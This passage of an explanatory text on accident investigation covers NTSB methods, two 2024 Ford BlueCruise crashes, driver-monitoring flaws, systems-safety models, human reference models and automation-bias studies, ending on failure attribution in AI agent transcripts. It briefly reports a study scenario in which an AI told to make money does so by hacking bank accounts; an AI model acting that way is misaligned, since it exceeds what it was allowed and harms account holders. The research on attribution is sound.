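2. *Admit parties.* The board gives organisations with technical knowledge, such as the manufacturer, a formal role in gathering facts.
3. *Establish the facts.* Specialists write down what happened and leave the explanation for later.
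4. *Analyse them.* Board staff work out what the facts mean and which possible causes they can rule out.
5. *State findings.* These are numbered conclusions, each resting on the analysis.
6. *Determine the probable cause.* The board's members vote on the statement and on any contributing factors.
7. *Recommend changes.* The board addresses these to whoever could prevent a similar accident, but cannot order anyone to comply.

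Letting the manufacturer take part in an investigation is risky because it has an interest in the result, but often nobody else can explain how the machine works. Under the form they sign for the NTSB, party representatives may not withhold anything relevant and can lose their status for conduct that harms the investigation. Lawyers and insurers' representatives may not take part. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigation Procedures* (2021), parties may propose their own findings, but they do not take part in the board's analysis.

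Keeping facts apart from analysis means that a reader who rejects the board's explanation can still use its evidence. It also matters in court.

### Why boards leave out blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and says that apportioning blame or liability is not its purpose. People have good reason to say little to investigators if they expect the report to be used against them.

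Annex 13 covers only aircraft, but the NTSB follows a similar rule for every kind of accident. Its regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, describes NTSB investigations as fact-finding proceedings that have no adverse parties and do not determine anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame".

The U.S. Code forbids anyone to use any part of a board report in a civil action for damages over the accident. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter company's lawsuit in which a federal court in Washington State threw out a board report, along with the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. eCFR's *Definitions* distinguishes the board's own report, which contains the probable cause and falls under the ban, from the investigators' factual report, which litigants may use. A lawyer can therefore use the factual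 report to prove how fast a car was going, but can't show the jury the board's opinion of why it crashed.

Prosecutors can still bring charges based on other evidence. One of the drivers in the case below was charged with homicide while driving under the influence, and the charge was still pending when Newsday reported on it in March 2026. The other driver declined, through his lawyer, to be interviewed by the board.

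### Two crashes with BlueCruise switched on

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (HIR-26-02, 2026) covers two crashes eight days apart. Both drivers were in 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es and had switched on BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on approved highways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over.

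| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 24 February 2024, 9:48 p.m. | 3 March 2024, 3:16 a.m. |
| Ford's speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| What the Ford hit | A Honda stopped in the centre lane | A Hyundai stopped in the left lane behind a Toyota |
| Deaths | The Honda's driver | The drivers of both stopped cars |
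| Alcohol in the Ford's driver | No signs at the scene | An estimated 0.14–0.19 g/dL; the legal standard is 0.08 |
| Braking or evasive steering | None by driver or system | None by driver or system |

The investigators first ruled out bad weather, inadequate road design and a mechanical defect in either Ford. They then asked whether an attentive driver could have avoided the stopped cars. At both sites, another driver just ahead of the Ford had swerved around them.

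In San Antonio, the driver had a clear view of 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. The Philadelphia case is less clear-cut because a curve and a crest limited the view to about 524 feet, which is 5 seconds at 71 mph and nearly 8 at the speed limit, and the car that swerved may have blocked part of that view. The board concluded that an attentive driver travelling at the speed limit would probably have had time at least to begin avoiding the crash. Because this conclusion assumes both attention and a lower speed, it doesn't settle whether attention alone would have been enough at 71 mph.

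### How investigators worked out where the drivers were looking

A camera on the Mach-E's steering column tracks the driver's eyes, and its software warns a driver who looks away from the road for five seconds. After a crash, the module that runs the camera keeps the last five seconds of readings and one photograph.

In San Antonio, the driver's glances in those five seconds were, in order:

- navigation screen, 1.4 seconds
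- road, 0.4 seconds
- navigation screen, 1.6 seconds
- road, 0.4 seconds
- navigation screen, 1.0 second
- road, 0.2 seconds, then impact

He looked at the road for a total of one second. (The factual part of the report puts the total at no more than 0.4 seconds, which doesn't match the glances listed in its analysis.) The software still classed him as attentive, because a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds was enough to restart its timer.

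Data that the car had sent wirelessly to Ford went further back and showed that the driver had received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each warning meant that he had been looking away for at least five seconds and possibly eight. Adding the four seconds from the camera, investigators estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He told police that he was following directions to a charging station, but according to Ford's notes of a later conversation, he said he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

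In the Philadelphia crash, the software recorded the driver as looking through the windshield for the full five seconds and classified her as attentive with high confidence. However, a photograph taken two seconds before impact showed her holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. Her phone records showed no call or text in progress, but they would not show whether she was using an app, and investigators never got access to the phone.

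The investigators therefore tested whether the software could record attention to the road while someone looked at a phone in that position. In November 2024, at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan, they put an *exemplar driver*, a stand-in of similar height, into an identical parked car. They adjusted the steering column until the camera's view matched the crash photograph, then matched the position of the stand-in's face, arms and fingers. He looked at a series of targets, saying "done" each time, and the investigators noted how the software classified his gaze.

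| Where the stand-in looked | How the software classified it |
|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instruments |
| Phone at the top of the wheel, upright or sideways | Front windshield |
| Windshield | Front windshield |
| Just below the windshield | Instruments, except in one condition, where it alternated with front windshield |

The camera points up at the driver's face, so it can't capture an object between the top of the steering wheel and the windshield. A driver looking at a phone there appears to be looking at the road.

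This test had only one subject, who was three inches taller than the real driver, but one clear case is enough to show that the software *could* make this mistake. Whether the driver was looking at her phone is a separate question, and the board says only that she was "likely" using it.

### What the cars did not record

BlueCruise has its own module, which is supposed to store images of the road ahead and what the sensors detected. In San Antonio it recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but police footage showed its hazard lights flashing afterwards, and investigators never found out why the data was missing. So nobody knows whether the sensors missed the Honda or detected it and the software didn't act, and an engineer would fix those faults in different ways.

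The Philadelphia module recorded the crash, but by design it kept only two seconds of data from before the impact. The system detected the stopped Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact. It gave the detection a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and automatic braking required a 5. The recording was too short to show when the car ahead had changed lanes, so it could not be used to determine how long the Ford's driver could have seen the Hyundai.

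Ford's continuous wireless data didn't fill the gap, because they stopped five and a half minutes before the San Antonio crash and covered none of the Philadelphia trip.

No device on either car recorded whether the driver had switched on Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which adjusts the car's speed to the limit. The board inferred that the system was off in the Philadelphia crash because it allows at most 20 mph over the limit, or 65 mph in that work zone, and the car was going faster. This assumes that the car's camera had read the 45 mph signs. The car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph, so the system would have allowed 75 mph if the camera had missed them. The board considered it unlikely that the camera had missed the signs, since they were clearly visible, but a record of whether the system was on would have settled the question.

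Investigators also depended on Ford to read much of what the cars had stored. Police could download the airbag modules, which gave the speeds and showed that nobody had braked. But Ford had to decrypt the BlueCruise data and needed a special tool from a supplier to read the driver-monitoring data. According to the NTSB, without Ford's help neither its investigators nor the police could even have told whether BlueCruise was on.

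An *event data recorder* stores a short span of vehicle data around a crash. If a car has one, US regulations specify what it must capture, but they do not include the state of any driving automation. The European Union requires new passenger cars to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash, which in effect covers systems like BlueCruise.

### What the board recommended

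The board's members adopted their conclusions at a public meeting on 31 March 2026. The synopsis that the NTSB issued for the meeting listed findings, probable causes and recommendations but left out the reasoning, which came with the full report. There were six new recommendations:

- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for partial automation, covering how safety systems work together, how the design keeps drivers engaged, and maximum speeds.
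- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, should require cars with partial automation to notify their manufacturer of reportable crashes.
- NHTSA should require those cars to record whether the automation was available and engaged, what alerts it gave, and any faults.
- NHTSA should require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road and can distinguish the road from a phone held in front of it.
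- Ford should make the same improvements to its driver monitoring.
- Ford should require automatic emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is, and set tighter limits on speeding.

In 2017, after a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, the board first asked for data on automated driving to be defined and recorded. In the 2026 report it closed those requests, judging the action taken on them unacceptable, and replaced them with the new recommendation.

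### Who comes first in the probable cause

The board attributes both crashes partly to *overreliance*, which means depending on an automated system beyond what it can do, with too little monitoring.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The driver's failure to respond, due to distraction stemming from overreliance and disengagement | The driver's failure to respond, due to alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction stemming from overreliance and misuse |
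| Contributing factors | The Ford system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda; the Honda's position, possibly due to its own driver's drinking | Driving about 27 mph over the limit; Ford's inadequate integration of its speed control with BlueCruise |
| In the findings only | Driver monitoring that a brief glance could reset; the lack of federal guidance | Driver monitoring that couldn't tell a phone from the road; the lack of federal guidance |

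Both statements of cause list the driver first. Both also include Ford's design as a contributing factor, described as a limitation of the vehicle in the San Antonio statement and as a failing of the company in the Philadelphia one. Neither mentions federal oversight, although more than half of the 20 findings concern Ford's design or federal requirements.

The but-for test can't produce this order, because it doesn't rank causes. Its answer also depends on which outcome is being explained. For the San Antonio crash, the board calculated the effect of automatic braking that started 146 feet from the Honda, the distance a car would need to stop from 62 mph under a federal standard that takes effect in 2029. The Ford would still have hit the Honda, but at about 39 mph instead of 74. According to a study the board cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury is under 1% at the lower speed and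 about 76% at the higher. On these assumptions, the lack of braking made little difference to whether there was a crash, but probably a great deal to whether anyone died.

There are good reasons to leave out some of the federal failings. NHTSA missed a deadline for a rule on technology to stop drunk driving, but that deadline was in November 2024, after both crashes. Better recorders would have helped the investigators but would not have prevented either crash. The lack of driver-monitoring standards is a stronger candidate for inclusion, since the board had asked NHTSA for them in 2020, though a regulation might not have come in time for a 2022 car.

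It is harder to see why both statements omit the monitoring system. When a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Mountain View, California, in 2018, the board named the car's ineffective monitoring of its driver as a contributing factor. After a 2019 Tesla crash in Delray Beach, Florida, the board named NHTSA's failure to check manufacturers' safeguards. The board can therefore include driver monitoring and regulatory oversight in a probable cause statement, and the 2026 report doesn't explain why it didn't include both.

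"Overreliance" is also a weak explanation. The report defines it as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations it wasn't designed for. By that definition, anyone who is distracted while BlueCruise is on is overrelying on it. Saying that the distraction *stemmed from* overreliance adds the claim that the driver would have watched the road more closely if the car had not been driving itself. The board supports this claim with studies in which drivers did more unrelated tasks while partial automation was on. These studies are decent evidence about drivers in general but weaker evidence about the Philadelphia driver, because she had been drinking, the board never interviewed her, and nobody established how well she knew the system.

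In an earlier case, the board ranked the failures of a driver, a machine and a company. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and the operator was watching a video on her phone. In 2019 the board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators and, lower on the list, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The findings describe the software's mistakes, but the probable cause covers them only indirectly, through the company's failure to manage them. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator later pleaded guilty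 to endangerment.

### The systems critique

Safety researchers have objected for decades that findings of probable cause single out one link in a long chain, and that this link tends to be the operator. An investigator can always trace the chain further back, from the driver's failure to notice the Honda to the navigation screen, the monitoring software, Ford's design decisions and the regulations Ford worked under. The investigator chooses where to stop. It is tempting to stop at the operator because he was there at the end, and because there is nearly always an instruction he didn't follow. Hindsight also makes the hazard look more obvious than it was.

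Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, argued in 1997 that the last error before an accident is often close to incidental. He reasoned that organisations under pressure to save money and effort drift towards the limits of safe operation, where if one mistake doesn't cause an accident, another eventually will. His *AcciMap* is a diagram with government at the top, then regulators, companies, managers and staff, and the physical events at the bottom. Arrows show how decisions at each level affected those below.

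Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed *STAMP* (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. Each person, program or organisation that controls something acts on a model of the situation, which is kept up to date by feedback. Accidents happen when that model is wrong or the controls don't fit together, even if no part has broken. Leveson's method for investigating accidents on this basis is *CAST* (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). The investigator identifies the hazard, maps the control structure that should have prevented it, examines why each controller's actions made sense at the time, and then looks for flaws in the structure as a whole.

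The table applies the middle part of CAST to San Antonio, using facts from the board's report.

| Controller | What it was supposed to do | What it had to go on | Why control failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Watch the road and take over | Light traffic, directions on a central screen, two recent warnings | His glances at the road were too short to recognise a stopped car |
| Driver-monitoring software | Warn a driver who looks away | The direction of his gaze and a five-second timer | Each brief glance restarted the timer |
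| Cruise control and automatic braking | Slow down for vehicles ahead | Radar and camera; whether they detected the Honda is unknown | Above 65 mph, cruise control ignores stationary vehicles by design; Ford didn't expect automatic braking to react in such conditions |
| Ford | Make the parts cover each other's weaknesses | Its knowledge of the sensors; wireless data that left out airbag deployment | It allowed hands-free driving up to 80 mph, and the owner's manual didn't specifically mention the 65 mph rule |
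| NHTSA | Set requirements and watch for defects | Crash reports from manufacturers who may not know of a crash | It had no standard for driver monitoring in such cars |

The probable cause doesn't show how these factors combined. Between 65 and 80 mph at night, cruise control would not slow for a stopped car and automatic braking probably wouldn't either, so the driver had to brake. The system meant to keep him watching the road accepted a glance of a fifth of a second. Ford could defend each decision separately, and it says it disabled the response to stationary vehicles because false alarms would make cars brake without cause. After the report came out, Ford told CNN, in a story on the website of the Texas television station KVIA, that the board had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". In Leveson's terms, a system can be badly designed even if it has no such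 defects or failures.

The missing data hampers investigators, but in a CAST analysis it is also a flaw in the control structure, because a manufacturer and a regulator that don't hear about crashes can't learn how people use the system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the board contacted it. NHTSA relies on manufacturers' reports, and by December 2025 it had received 2,439 from Tesla, whose cars often report crashes automatically, and 35 from Ford. The board took the gap as a sign that crashes go unreported.

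However, a flaw in the structure isn't necessarily a cause of this crash. Nothing in the report suggests that faster crash reports would have led Ford to change the car before February 2024. CAST is better at finding things to fix than at showing which of them affected the outcome. It has no equivalent of the but-for test, and two analysts may draw the structure differently.

### What the boards can say in reply

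Boards can point out that everything in the table above came from an ordinary board report. The critique is of one sentence in that report, which US law requires the NTSB to include. None of the six new recommendations is addressed to drivers, and in the NTSB's press release, chairwoman Jennifer Homendy put the onus on "manufacturers and federal regulators". If the aim is prevention, the recommendations matter more than the order of the causes. A board also has to support its findings with evidence, and it is far easier to show that a driver looked away than that a missing regulation would have saved a life.

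This is a good defence of the investigations but a weaker defence of the format, because most people will never read the 20 findings, and the same press release had automation overreliance in its headline.

Boards also do not have to rank causes. Annex 13 allows reports to list causes, contributing factors or both, and Canada's Transportation Safety Board puts the two together under one heading. Australia's board has defined a contributing factor as, roughly, something whose absence would probably have prevented the accident, made it less serious, or prevented another contributing factor. This is a but-for test that allows for uncertainty, and its last part lets investigators include earlier decisions. In the supplier payment, the 20-second quota would count as a contributing factor if the clerk would probably have checked the register given more time.

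## Working out what the person would have done

To judge what difference a person made, investigators need to know what that person would have done if something else had been different. For example, they might ask whether the clerk in the supplier payment would have rejected a form that showed the old account number, or whether the driver would have watched the road if the car had not been steering itself. Engineers can sometimes restore a machine to an earlier state and run it again, but nobody can do that with a person. The clerk now knows that the email was forged, so repeating the task would show very little about the original decision.

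Investigators have three substitutes:

- In a *simulator re-enactment*, they put other people into a copy of the situation and record what those people do.
- With a *reference model*, they run a set of equations for how a competent operator notices a hazard and reacts to it through the events of the accident.
- In the *substitution test*, they ask whether a comparable person with the same training and information would have done the same.

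All three describe people like the one in the accident, and an investigator still has to argue from them to the individual.

### Could flight 1549 have reached a runway?

On 15 January 2009, a US Airways Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain ditched in the Hudson River, and everyone on board survived. To find out whether he could have landed at an airport instead, the NTSB had pilots attempt it that April in an Airbus engineering simulator in Toulouse, with the same wind, weight and flight path up to the loss of thrust. Five of the 20 runs were unusable because of poor data or malfunctions.

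| Runway attempted | Usable runs | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

These figures imply a slightly better than even chance of reaching an airport, but investigators had briefed the pilots beforehand, and everyone who landed had turned towards the runway at once. The real crew first had to recognise how much thrust they had lost and decide what to do. Investigators allowed 35 seconds for this in a single run to runway 13, the most promising of the three, and the pilot didn't reach it. The allowance was not generous, since the captain took 12 seconds just to take over the controls, and about a minute passed before he told air traffic control that they might end up in the Hudson.

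The immediate turns show that a runway was within gliding range when the birds hit. The delay matters because the runway was probably out of reach by the time the captain knew enough to make an informed decision. The immediate turns therefore don't show that his decision deprived his passengers of a runway landing. The board concluded that ditching "provided the highest probability that the accident would be survivable".

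One failed simulator run is weak evidence for such a firm conclusion, and investigators could easily have repeated it ten times. But the decision is defensible without it, because nearly half of the attempts failed even when the pilots knew in advance what would happen, and a direct return to LaGuardia meant crossing Manhattan.

### Competent drivers made of equations

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h, and requires that they not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It provides two models of a "competent and careful human driver" for deciding what counts as preventable. If the modelled driver would also have crashed, the collision was unpreventable by human standards.

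When another car cuts in, the first model works as follows:

1. The other car's centre moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, which starts the clock.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts, and it starts only if a collision is less than two seconds away.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to about three quarters of the acceleration due to gravity.

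The second model represents a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes less hard, but who anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to the risk.

Small differences in reaction time can determine whether a driver could have avoided a crash. A car's stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is its speed, *t* the driver's reaction time and *a* the deceleration. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) when an obstacle appears 50 metres ahead, and it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. Braking alone takes 25 metres. For simplicity, the table assumes that the brakes reach full force at once.

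| Reaction time | Distance before braking | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 s (second UN model) | 15 m | 40 m | Stops 10 m short |
| 1.15 s (first UN model) | 23 m | 48 m | Stops 2 m short |
| 1.5 s | 30 m | 55 m | Hits the obstacle at 20 mph |
| 2.5 s | 50 m | 75 m | Hits the obstacle at 45 mph |

The conclusion depends on whether the investigator assumes a reaction time above or below 1.25 seconds. An investigator who assumes 1.15 seconds will report that a competent driver would have stopped in time, and one who assumes 1.5 seconds will report that nobody could have, though braking would still have cut the impact speed by more than half.

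No single reaction time is right for every crash. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, built a model that generates reaction times instead of assuming them. Their simulated driver expects other cars to follow the rules. As events depart from that expectation, surprise accumulates, and when it reaches a threshold the driver makes a new plan. This takes about one second if the driver is close behind a car that brakes hard. In a British simulator study used for comparison, people took 3.5 to 4.5 seconds to respond to an oncoming car that drifted into their lane, counting from the moment it began to turn. They spent part of that time working out where the other car was going. An investigator therefore has to justify both the reaction time and the moment from which it is measured.

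The UN's two models often brake at different times from real drivers and from each other. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested them on 38 recorded near-crashes in which another car cut in front of an American volunteer, replacing the volunteer's evasive action with each model's response. The first model braked later than the volunteer in 27 of the 34 cases where it braked, typically by half a second, and crashed in three. The second braked earlier than the volunteer in 28 of the 38 cases and never crashed, but it once braked for a car two lanes away.

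The comparison of crashes is a little unfair, since a near-crash is by definition a crash that the driver avoided. Even so, the volunteers were not elite drivers, and two thirds of them were under 35. An investigator who relied on the first model would have judged three crashes unpreventable when ordinary drivers had prevented them. The second model errs the other way, and an investigator who relied on it could blame a driver for missing a hazard that no reasonable person would have braked for.

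### What the model takes for granted

Companies also use reference models to explain individual crashes. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out between stopped vehicles near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) explains that the company's established model, NIEON, represents a driver who is unimpaired and always has "eyes on the conflict".

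The result is plausible because, if the car and the human brake equally hard, a reaction-time difference of about 0.3 seconds is enough to explain the gap between 14 mph and 6 mph. But the comparison starts when the child comes into view and assumes the human was also driving at 17 mph. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, regards this as the flaw. He argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful driver would have allowed for children and double-parked cars at drop-off time before any child ran out. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

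Koopman is right that the model leaves out the possibility of slowing down beforehand. A driver who had already slowed to 10 mph could not have hit the girl at 14 mph. In the stopping-distance example, a driver doing 34 mph instead of 45 could take nearly 2.4 seconds to react and still stop in time. Whether a careful driver *would* have slowed down on the street where the girl was hit is a separate question of fact. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one. The board had not determined a probable cause when it released those facts in March, and NHTSA was investigating whether the car had shown appropriate caution.

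Waymo has since introduced a successor called ReD, built by Schumann and colleagues, several of whom were working for Waymo. Waymo (2026) says ReD can also represent a driver who slows down before any conflict arises. That would answer Koopman's objection, but Schumann and colleagues tested ReD against human data in three situations that all begin with another vehicle doing something unexpected.

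### Would someone else have done the same?

The substitution test comes from aviation. Neil Johnston proposed it in the 1990s, and the psychologist James Reason popularized it as a way for employers to decide whether an error deserved punishment. Investigators of cause can use it too, as long as they remember that a normal act can still be a cause.

Flight 1549 hit the water at a descent angle of 3.4 degrees, and the NTSB found that the captain's difficulty in holding his intended speed contributed to the fuselage damage. In the simulator, pilots aimed for half a degree, in line with the assumptions used to certify the aircraft for ditching. In 11 of 12 usable runs, they came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. Only an Airbus test pilot with an unusual technique did better. So although the captain's flying contributed to the damage, another pilot would probably not have achieved the assumed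 angle either.

The easiest version of the test is to ask colleagues what they would have done, but it is also the least reliable. Few people would predict that they'd approve a plainly dangerous command, yet most of Anthropic's paid testers approved one. It is better to watch what people do when they don't know anything is wrong.

For the supplier payment, investigators could recruit 120 clerks from similar companies, hide the forged payment among ordinary ones, and assign the clerks at random to three versions of the task. The results below are invented.

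| Version | Clerks who approve the forged payment |
|---|---|
| Original form, 20 seconds | 36 of 40 |
| Original form, two minutes | 30 of 40 |
| Old account number beside the new one, 20 seconds | 8 of 40 |

With these results, the clerk passes the substitution test, because nine in ten others would also have approved. The experiment also allows a cautious inference about individuals. Out of every 40 clerks, 36 would approve with the original form and 8 with the improved one, so at least 28 of those 36 (78%) would approve with the original but reject with the improved one. The share can't exceed 89%, because only 32 clerks in 40 would reject with the improved form. The same reasoning gives 17% to 28% for the extra time. The form would then probably be a but-for cause of this clerk's approval, and the quota probably would not. With groups of 40, though, chance could shift all these figures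 somewhat.

The inference fails if the recruits differ from the clerk in a way that affects the decision. A clerk who had already approved 200 payments that morning, or who had been warned about this forger, is not comparable to a volunteer who has just started the task.

### Did the automation cause the inattention?

When investigators say that overreliance led to an accident, as the NTSB did about the BlueCruise crashes, they are making a causal claim. They need evidence that the person would have paid more attention, or judged better, without the automation.

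A driver who looks at a phone while the car steers itself might have looked at it anyway, in which case the automation did not cause the inattention. Or the driver might have already wanted to use the phone and switched on the automation to do so. The automation still made a difference if the driver would otherwise have left the phone alone. The most direct evidence about an individual would be a record of the same driver's glances on similar roads with the system off. If the long glances away began only after the driver started using the system, that would support the claim that the automation made a difference, although a new phone or a new job could also explain the change.

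The best evidence of what people in general would have done comes from experiments that assign the automation at random. *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave) reports three such experiments with 1,372 people, who solved puzzles designed to tempt them into a quick wrong answer. Some worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that people who consulted the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than those working alone when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Because people chose whether to consult it, those who did may have differed from those working alone. The 40-point gap between right and wrong advice is more reliable, because people were given one or the other at random.

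In one of these experiments, according to Futurism, people followed the chatbot's wrong advice 79.8% of the time. The 15-point drop is less striking but is better evidence of cause, because many of the people who followed the advice would have got the puzzle wrong by themselves. Suppose that half of people working alone make a mistake and that 65% do so after wrong advice. By the same arithmetic as for the clerks, the advice was a but-for cause of between 23% and 77% of the mistakes made after it. An investigator who knows only that someone followed bad advice can't tell whether that person would have made the mistake anyway.

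The range narrows sharply if people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, describes a measure that counts only cases in which a person first judged correctly and then changed to the system's wrong answer. These errors are much harder to explain away as ones the person would have made anyway. If a company had its clerks record a first impression before seeing the agent's work, investigators would have the same kind of evidence about a real failure, though this would take some extra time.

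Many studies of overreliance lack a group without automation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for half of the physicians. A newsletter by Patel reports that the errors were in three of the six cases, and that average scores were 73.3% with the errors and 84.9% without. Every physician had access to ChatGPT, so the trial shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not that the physicians would have done better with no advice.

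People don't always defer to machines. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9% of a public sample of 1,592 and 3.9% of cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point followed incorrect advice, and both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. The 9% can't be compared directly with Futurism's 79.8%, because the 9% is a share of the whole sample, while the 79.8% covers only cases where people had asked for advice and received a wrong answer. The two figures still show how much the result depends on the task and the method of counting.

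How much people defer also depends on conditions that an employer controls. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which a small bonus and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system and corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort. So if clerks approve the agent's payments because rejecting one means filling in three more screens, "the clerk relied too much on the agent" is a poor description of the cause. Findings on time pressure are mixed, so an investigator shouldn't assume that the clerk's 20 seconds increased reliance on the agent.

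### How investigators mislead themselves

Investigators know the outcome of a decision, which the person making it did not. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war. Those who were told the outcome judged it to have been more likely than those who weren't, even when asked to ignore what they had been told. This *hindsight bias* makes a forged email or a stopped car seem more obvious to an investigator than it was to the person at the time.

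*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. Experts show this bias too. Robert Caplan and colleagues (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of patients' care in which only the severity of the injury varied. The anaesthetists were about 30 percentage points less likely to rate the care as appropriate when the injury was permanent.

An investigator can reduce both biases by having reviewers judge the clerk's decision without knowing which payment was forged, or whether any was. Investigators can rarely hide the outcome from everybody, but even the lead investigator can set out what the clerk could see, second by second, before adding anything learned later.

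Another error is to blame a human operator for the failure of a system over which they had limited control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator blamed in this way. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, whereas the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from case studies of accidents, which don't show how common the pattern is. Naming the nearest human as a cause can still be correct. The clerk's approval was a cause, but it would be a mistake to look no further.

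Experiments on how people assign blame partly support the idea. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes of cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one of them had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human.

In the first study of the more recent *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, 50 people read about a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI at 80 for causality and 78 for blame, and the user at 42 and 45. This does not necessarily contradict Awad's finding, because the user had asked for something harmless, while Awad's human drivers had made a mistake of their own. In the version already described,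 where the user told the AI to hack the accounts, the user received higher ratings than the AI for both causality and blame, with blame at 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. The clerk, who was supposed to check the payment and approved it, is more like Awad's drivers, so investigators of such a case should expect to blame the person too much.

These experiments measure perceived causation, which can change even when the facts don't. In a later study in the same series, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user gave the same harmless instruction as before, but the average causality rating for the user fell from 51 to 25.

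## Finding the faulty step by reading an agent's transcript

An agent leaves a step-by-step record of its work. *Failure attribution* is the task of finding where in that record a failed run went wrong. This means identifying the *decisive step*, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, and the agent that took it. Identifying the agent matters because many systems divide a job among several agents, such as one that plans and another that searches the web.

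The decisive step is defined as the earliest one that passes the but-for test. Choosing the earliest is a convention, since a later step may have been just as necessary to the failure. A run may also have no decisive step, if the agent made two errors that were each enough to ruin it.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they attribute the failure to that component. In the supplier payment, the decisive step under the first rule is the agent putting the forged number on the form, but under the second it would be the clerk's approval if checking account numbers was the clerk's job. Because the two rules can pick different steps from the same events, a report that names a decisive step should also state which rule it used.

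### Reading in order and tracing backwards

Reading transcripts by hand is slow. In, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, hired experts who needed about half an hour for each of the longer runs. Most researchers therefore give the job to a language model, which can read in three simple ways:

- *All at once*: the model reads the whole transcript and names a step.
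- *Step by step*: the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first that it takes to be the decisive error.
- *Binary search*: the model decides which half of the transcript contains the error, then divides that half again, until only one step remains.

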